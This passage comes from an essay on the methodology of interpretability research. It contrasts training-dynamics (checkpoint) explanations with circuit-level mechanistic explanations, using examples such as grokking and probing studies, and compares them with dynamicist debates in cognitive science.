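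On questions with four relations, the model never got more than 3 out of 40 right during the long phase, and it ended that phase on zero. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the phase built machinery that the model reused for longer chains, or whether the model could already handle four relations but didn't show it.

Lam-Muir planned to measure, at successive checkpoints, how well a simple formula could predict the coming answer from the model's internal activity, using only questions the model couldn't yet answer. As the model learned, questions dropped out of this group, so any trend would have mixed changes in the model with changes in the questions. Lam-Muir therefore reported no trend and concluded that the next step has to be causal intervention. The study used one small model in an artificial world, but the same problem could affect any study that selects its test questions by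 what the model can't yet do.

A critic might fairly reply that in science several theories often fit the first results, and later experiments rule some out. Checkpoints are one way to do this, and Saphra gives an example from her own work. Her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds, found clusters of models that generalised differently, and suspected that training runs had become trapped in separate basins of the loss landscape. But one cluster could have been an earlier stage that slower runs had yet to leave. The checkpoints showed that, although some models escaped to the better cluster, those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which slow training couldn't explain.

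Each kind of evidence can therefore rule out explanations of the other kind. Saphra argues that a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it, so a circuit that forms long after the ability is a poor candidate. Barez and colleagues observe that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. Showing that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop requires interfering with its formation, which researchers can't do without knowing what the circuit is.

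### How far the cognitive-science dispute carries over

The dispute over finger movements was a more direct competition than the one in machine learning, because dynamicists and their critics were explaining the same event, the switch from one pattern to the other, over the same few seconds. Van Gelder's governor and the infants' reaches also concerned what a system does as it runs. Circuit explanations do too, but developmental explanations concern how a model changes during training, so the two usually explain different things. The closest equivalent to the old dispute would be over whether a law for how a model's activity changes as it processes a sentence could replace an account of its heads and MLPs.

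Dynamicists also have a much better law for training than for finger movements. Kelso's group had to infer the finger equation from behaviour, whereas engineers wrote the rule for gradient descent themselves. The rule's variables are the weights, so it easily meets Kaplan and Craver's demand that variables correspond to real parts. Researchers can also repeat a training run with one thing changed, which they can't do with a child's development.

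Nobody can follow a billion weights one by one, so researchers summarise them with a few quantities, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), the weight norm or the value that a maze agent places on red. This invites the old objection that such a quantity might only describe what the network does rather than explain it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a distinction much like Kaplan and Craver's. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the network itself rather than the product built around it, cite real entities, give the causal steps from start to finish, and could be refuted by evidence. This definition excludes explanations by general law, as well as Varma's account of grokking, which they say relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency instead of real entities.

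That last judgement is debatable. Efficiency in Varma's sense depends on logits and the weight norm, which are both measurable in an actual network. The account also correctly predicted ungrokking. In any case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining a field and don't mean that work outside it is useless.

Biderman and colleagues criticise most research on circuits as mere description, because a list of what a model computes doesn't say why those computations developed. In cognitive science, it was the people who wanted mechanisms who made this criticism, against people who offered laws of change. Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by "why", since Kaplan and Craver wanted to know what produces the behaviour now and Biderman's group wants to know what produced the model.

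A researcher who can read every number in a neural network still has to identify its working parts because, as Williams and colleagues note, neurons, weights and attention heads often don't match functional roles. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and they can't measure a brain that completely. Many networks are also closed to outsiders. Companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely release checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.
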